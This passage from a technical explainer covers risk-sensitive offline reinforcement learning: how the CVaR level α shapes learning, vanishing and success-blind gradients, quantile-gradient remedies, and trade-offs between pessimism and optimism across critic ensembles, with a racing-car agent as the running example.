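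One possible reason for the drop is that actions with the same crash return have the same CVaR when α is smaller than their crash probabilities. Suppose the car crashes with probability 0.06 at a moderate speed and 0.09 at a high speed. A crash returns −50, and a clean run returns 20 at the moderate speed and 25 at the high one. At α = 0.05, both speeds have a CVaR of −50, so the agent has no reason to prefer the safer one. At α = 0.1, the values are −22 and −42.5, so the agent prefers the moderate speed. Early in training, when crashes are frequent at almost any speed, a very small α could make it hard for the agent to learn which speeds are safer.

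RACER could run such a sweep because every setting could be tested in a simulator. An offline developer has only the dataset, and scoring the candidate policies with the learned critics can't settle which α to use, because the result depends on the α used for scoring. Suppose one policy is trained at α = 1 and another at α = 0.1. If training has found the best policy for each objective, the first will score higher on the ensemble mean and the second will score higher on the CVaR at 0.1.

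Held-out data only partly remove this circularity, because they can be used to test how well the critics predict the returns of recorded actions, while α matters most for unrecorded ones. With the pooled CVaR, the car takes the slow line at α = 0.2 and the fast one at 0.3, and we could find out which choice is better only by driving a few fast laps. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing NEUBAY's settings by testing policies inside its learned models, but this again requires the models to be calibrated.

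Most published results, including those for 1R2R and NEUBAY, come from methods tuned in the real environment, which avoids the problem. These scores show what a method can achieve with a good setting, not what a team without access to the environment should expect. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) warns that conservative algorithms are often sensitive to this setting and can fail outright if it is wrong.

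### Too little to learn from

A small α can also slow learning. The simplest way to optimise static CVaR is to run N trajectories with the current policy and update it on the worst αN of them. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give the estimated gradient as

(1/αN) Σ (Rᵢ − q) Σ ∇ log π(a|s)

The outer sum runs over trajectories whose return Rᵢ is at or below q, the α-quantile of the sample, and the inner sum runs over their steps. With 100 laps and α = 0.1, about 90 laps contribute only to setting q. Averages over ten laps are also about three times as noisy as averages over 100.

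The factor Rᵢ − q is never positive, so the update only makes the actions from bad laps less likely. If the car completes an excellent, safe lap on a new line, that lap doesn't directly make the line more likely. Greenberg and colleagues named this problem "blindness to success" in 2022. The gradient can also vanish. If 12 of the 100 laps crash with a return of −50, then q is −50, every selected lap has Rᵢ − q = 0, and the policy doesn't change despite the crashes.

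EPOpt discards data in this way, whereas RACER's critics learn from every stored transition. But if every available action has a crash probability above α, the gradient of the pooled CVaR can be just as flat.

The remedy that Luo and Delage propose maximises

(1 − ω) CVaR_α(Z) + ω × (average of VaR_β(Z) for β between 0 and α)

where ω is between 0 and 1. The average in the second term is itself CVaR_α, by the quantile formula, so ω doesn't change what the agent is trying to maximise. It changes how the agent estimates the gradient. Value at risk has a valid step-by-step decomposition, which lets the algorithm learn a quantile v(s, β) for each state and level from every transition.

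In the simplest version, the algorithm trains v(s, β) by quantile regression towards the target r + γv(s′, u), where u is a random level. The policy update uses the same weights as the regression. At level 0.1, an action gets credit of 0.1 when it leads to a target at or above the quantile and −0.9 when it leads to one below, so successes now contribute to the update.

Luo and Delage tested the combined gradient in tasks where one can see whether the agent has learned to avoid the risky option. They report that it needed far fewer samples than the plain CVaR gradient and consistently outperformed the other methods they tried. Their policy uses only the current state, although the best policy for static CVaR may also depend on past rewards. The method also needs new trajectories from the current policy, so it suits online training or rollouts in a learned model more than direct training on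 a fixed dataset.

Other remedies change which trajectories the agent sees or how it counts their rewards. Greenberg and colleagues sampled dangerous conditions more often, which requires some control over the environment's randomness. Return capping, introduced in 2025, counts a trajectory's rewards only until their total reaches an estimate of the best achievable α-quantile, so every trajectory contributes to an ordinary expected-return update. The recursion of Muni and colleagues similarly counts progress towards a target.

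### Gambles that more data would settle

At every α, the pooled CVaR gives the same score to the disputed fast line, where only the fifth critic predicts a 0, and to a line that all five critics give a 10% chance of a 0. A few laps would settle the dispute, but the 10% risk would remain after any number of laps.

Suppose the car will drive 100 laps and a 0 only wastes one lap. The agent can try the disputed line and switch to the slow one after its first 0, since only the fifth critic allows for a 0. If the fifth critic is right, the trial loses an average of 20 points over the 100 laps compared with driving slowly throughout. If the other four are right, it gains 4,000. With a 20% chance that the fifth critic is right, the expected total is 9,196, against 6,000 for the slow line. In the worst tenth of cases the total is 5,940, so the trial risks 60 points for an average gain of 3,196. An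 agent that applies the pooled CVaR to one lap at a time never tries the disputed line. If a 0 wrecks the car, the trial risks far more than 60 points.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds that pessimism does more harm when a policy will keep learning after offline training. If offline training gives an action almost no probability, the agent may never try it again, even with plenty of online experience. They point to research on language models in which reinforcement learning mostly reweighted behaviours the model already had. This is a position paper, and its clearest examples of adaptive policies outperforming fixed ones come from problems like the slot machine. They also concede that relaxing conservatism brings back overestimation, and that moderate conservatism may still be necessary.

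*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies offline with different balances between predicted return and model uncertainty, then fine-tuned them online. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in the data, but the most optimistic one did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. This reversal also appeared in four further controlled settings with different tasks and data.

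Tuning a single penalty for this purpose would require repeating the offline training and online fine-tuning for every value. The researchers' algorithm, HiP3, instead trains a pool of policies and lets the agent choose among them according to its current state. It treats return and certainty as separate objectives because a weighted sum can miss useful compromises. If three policies have return and certainty scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), no pair of weights ranks the middle one first. HiP3 had the best average performance on both unchanged and changed tasks. Its pessimistic policies avoid model uncertainty rather than maximise a tail average, so the result applies to CVaR only by analogy.

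A developer using CVaR can get some of the same flexibility from the composite measure of Eriksson and colleagues, which has one level for the spread within each critic and another for the spread across critics. Setting these to 0.1 within critics and 1 across them gives the average CVaR, which is 80 for the disputed line and 0 for the line with the agreed 10% risk. If the slow line scores 60, the agent explores the disputed line and avoids the one with the agreed risk. Averaging hides a single critic's low estimate, which is a serious fault when a crash would do great harm but useful when the agent can test that estimate with little harm. Before deployment, the developer can lower the level across critics to 0.1, which reduces the disputed line's score to 0 as well.

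The agent could also adjust its caution as it drives. Hong and colleagues train a critic that takes a confidence setting δ as an input and outputs a lower bound that the true value should exceed with probability 1 − δ. In the version for small problems, the penalty is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of times the state and action appear together in the data, so it is about twice as large at δ = 0.05 as at δ = 0.5. During deployment, the agent shifts towards the settings of δ whose value estimates best fit its new observations. Hong and colleagues report better results than existing conservative algorithms on Atari games.

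Separate levels work only if the critics keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart, and RACER's critics mix them by design. Their loss favors wide distributions for untried speeds, so missing data also widen each critic's distribution. A composite measure applied to these critics would treat an untried speed partly as a known risk, and the agent would avoid it even with the level across critics set to 1.
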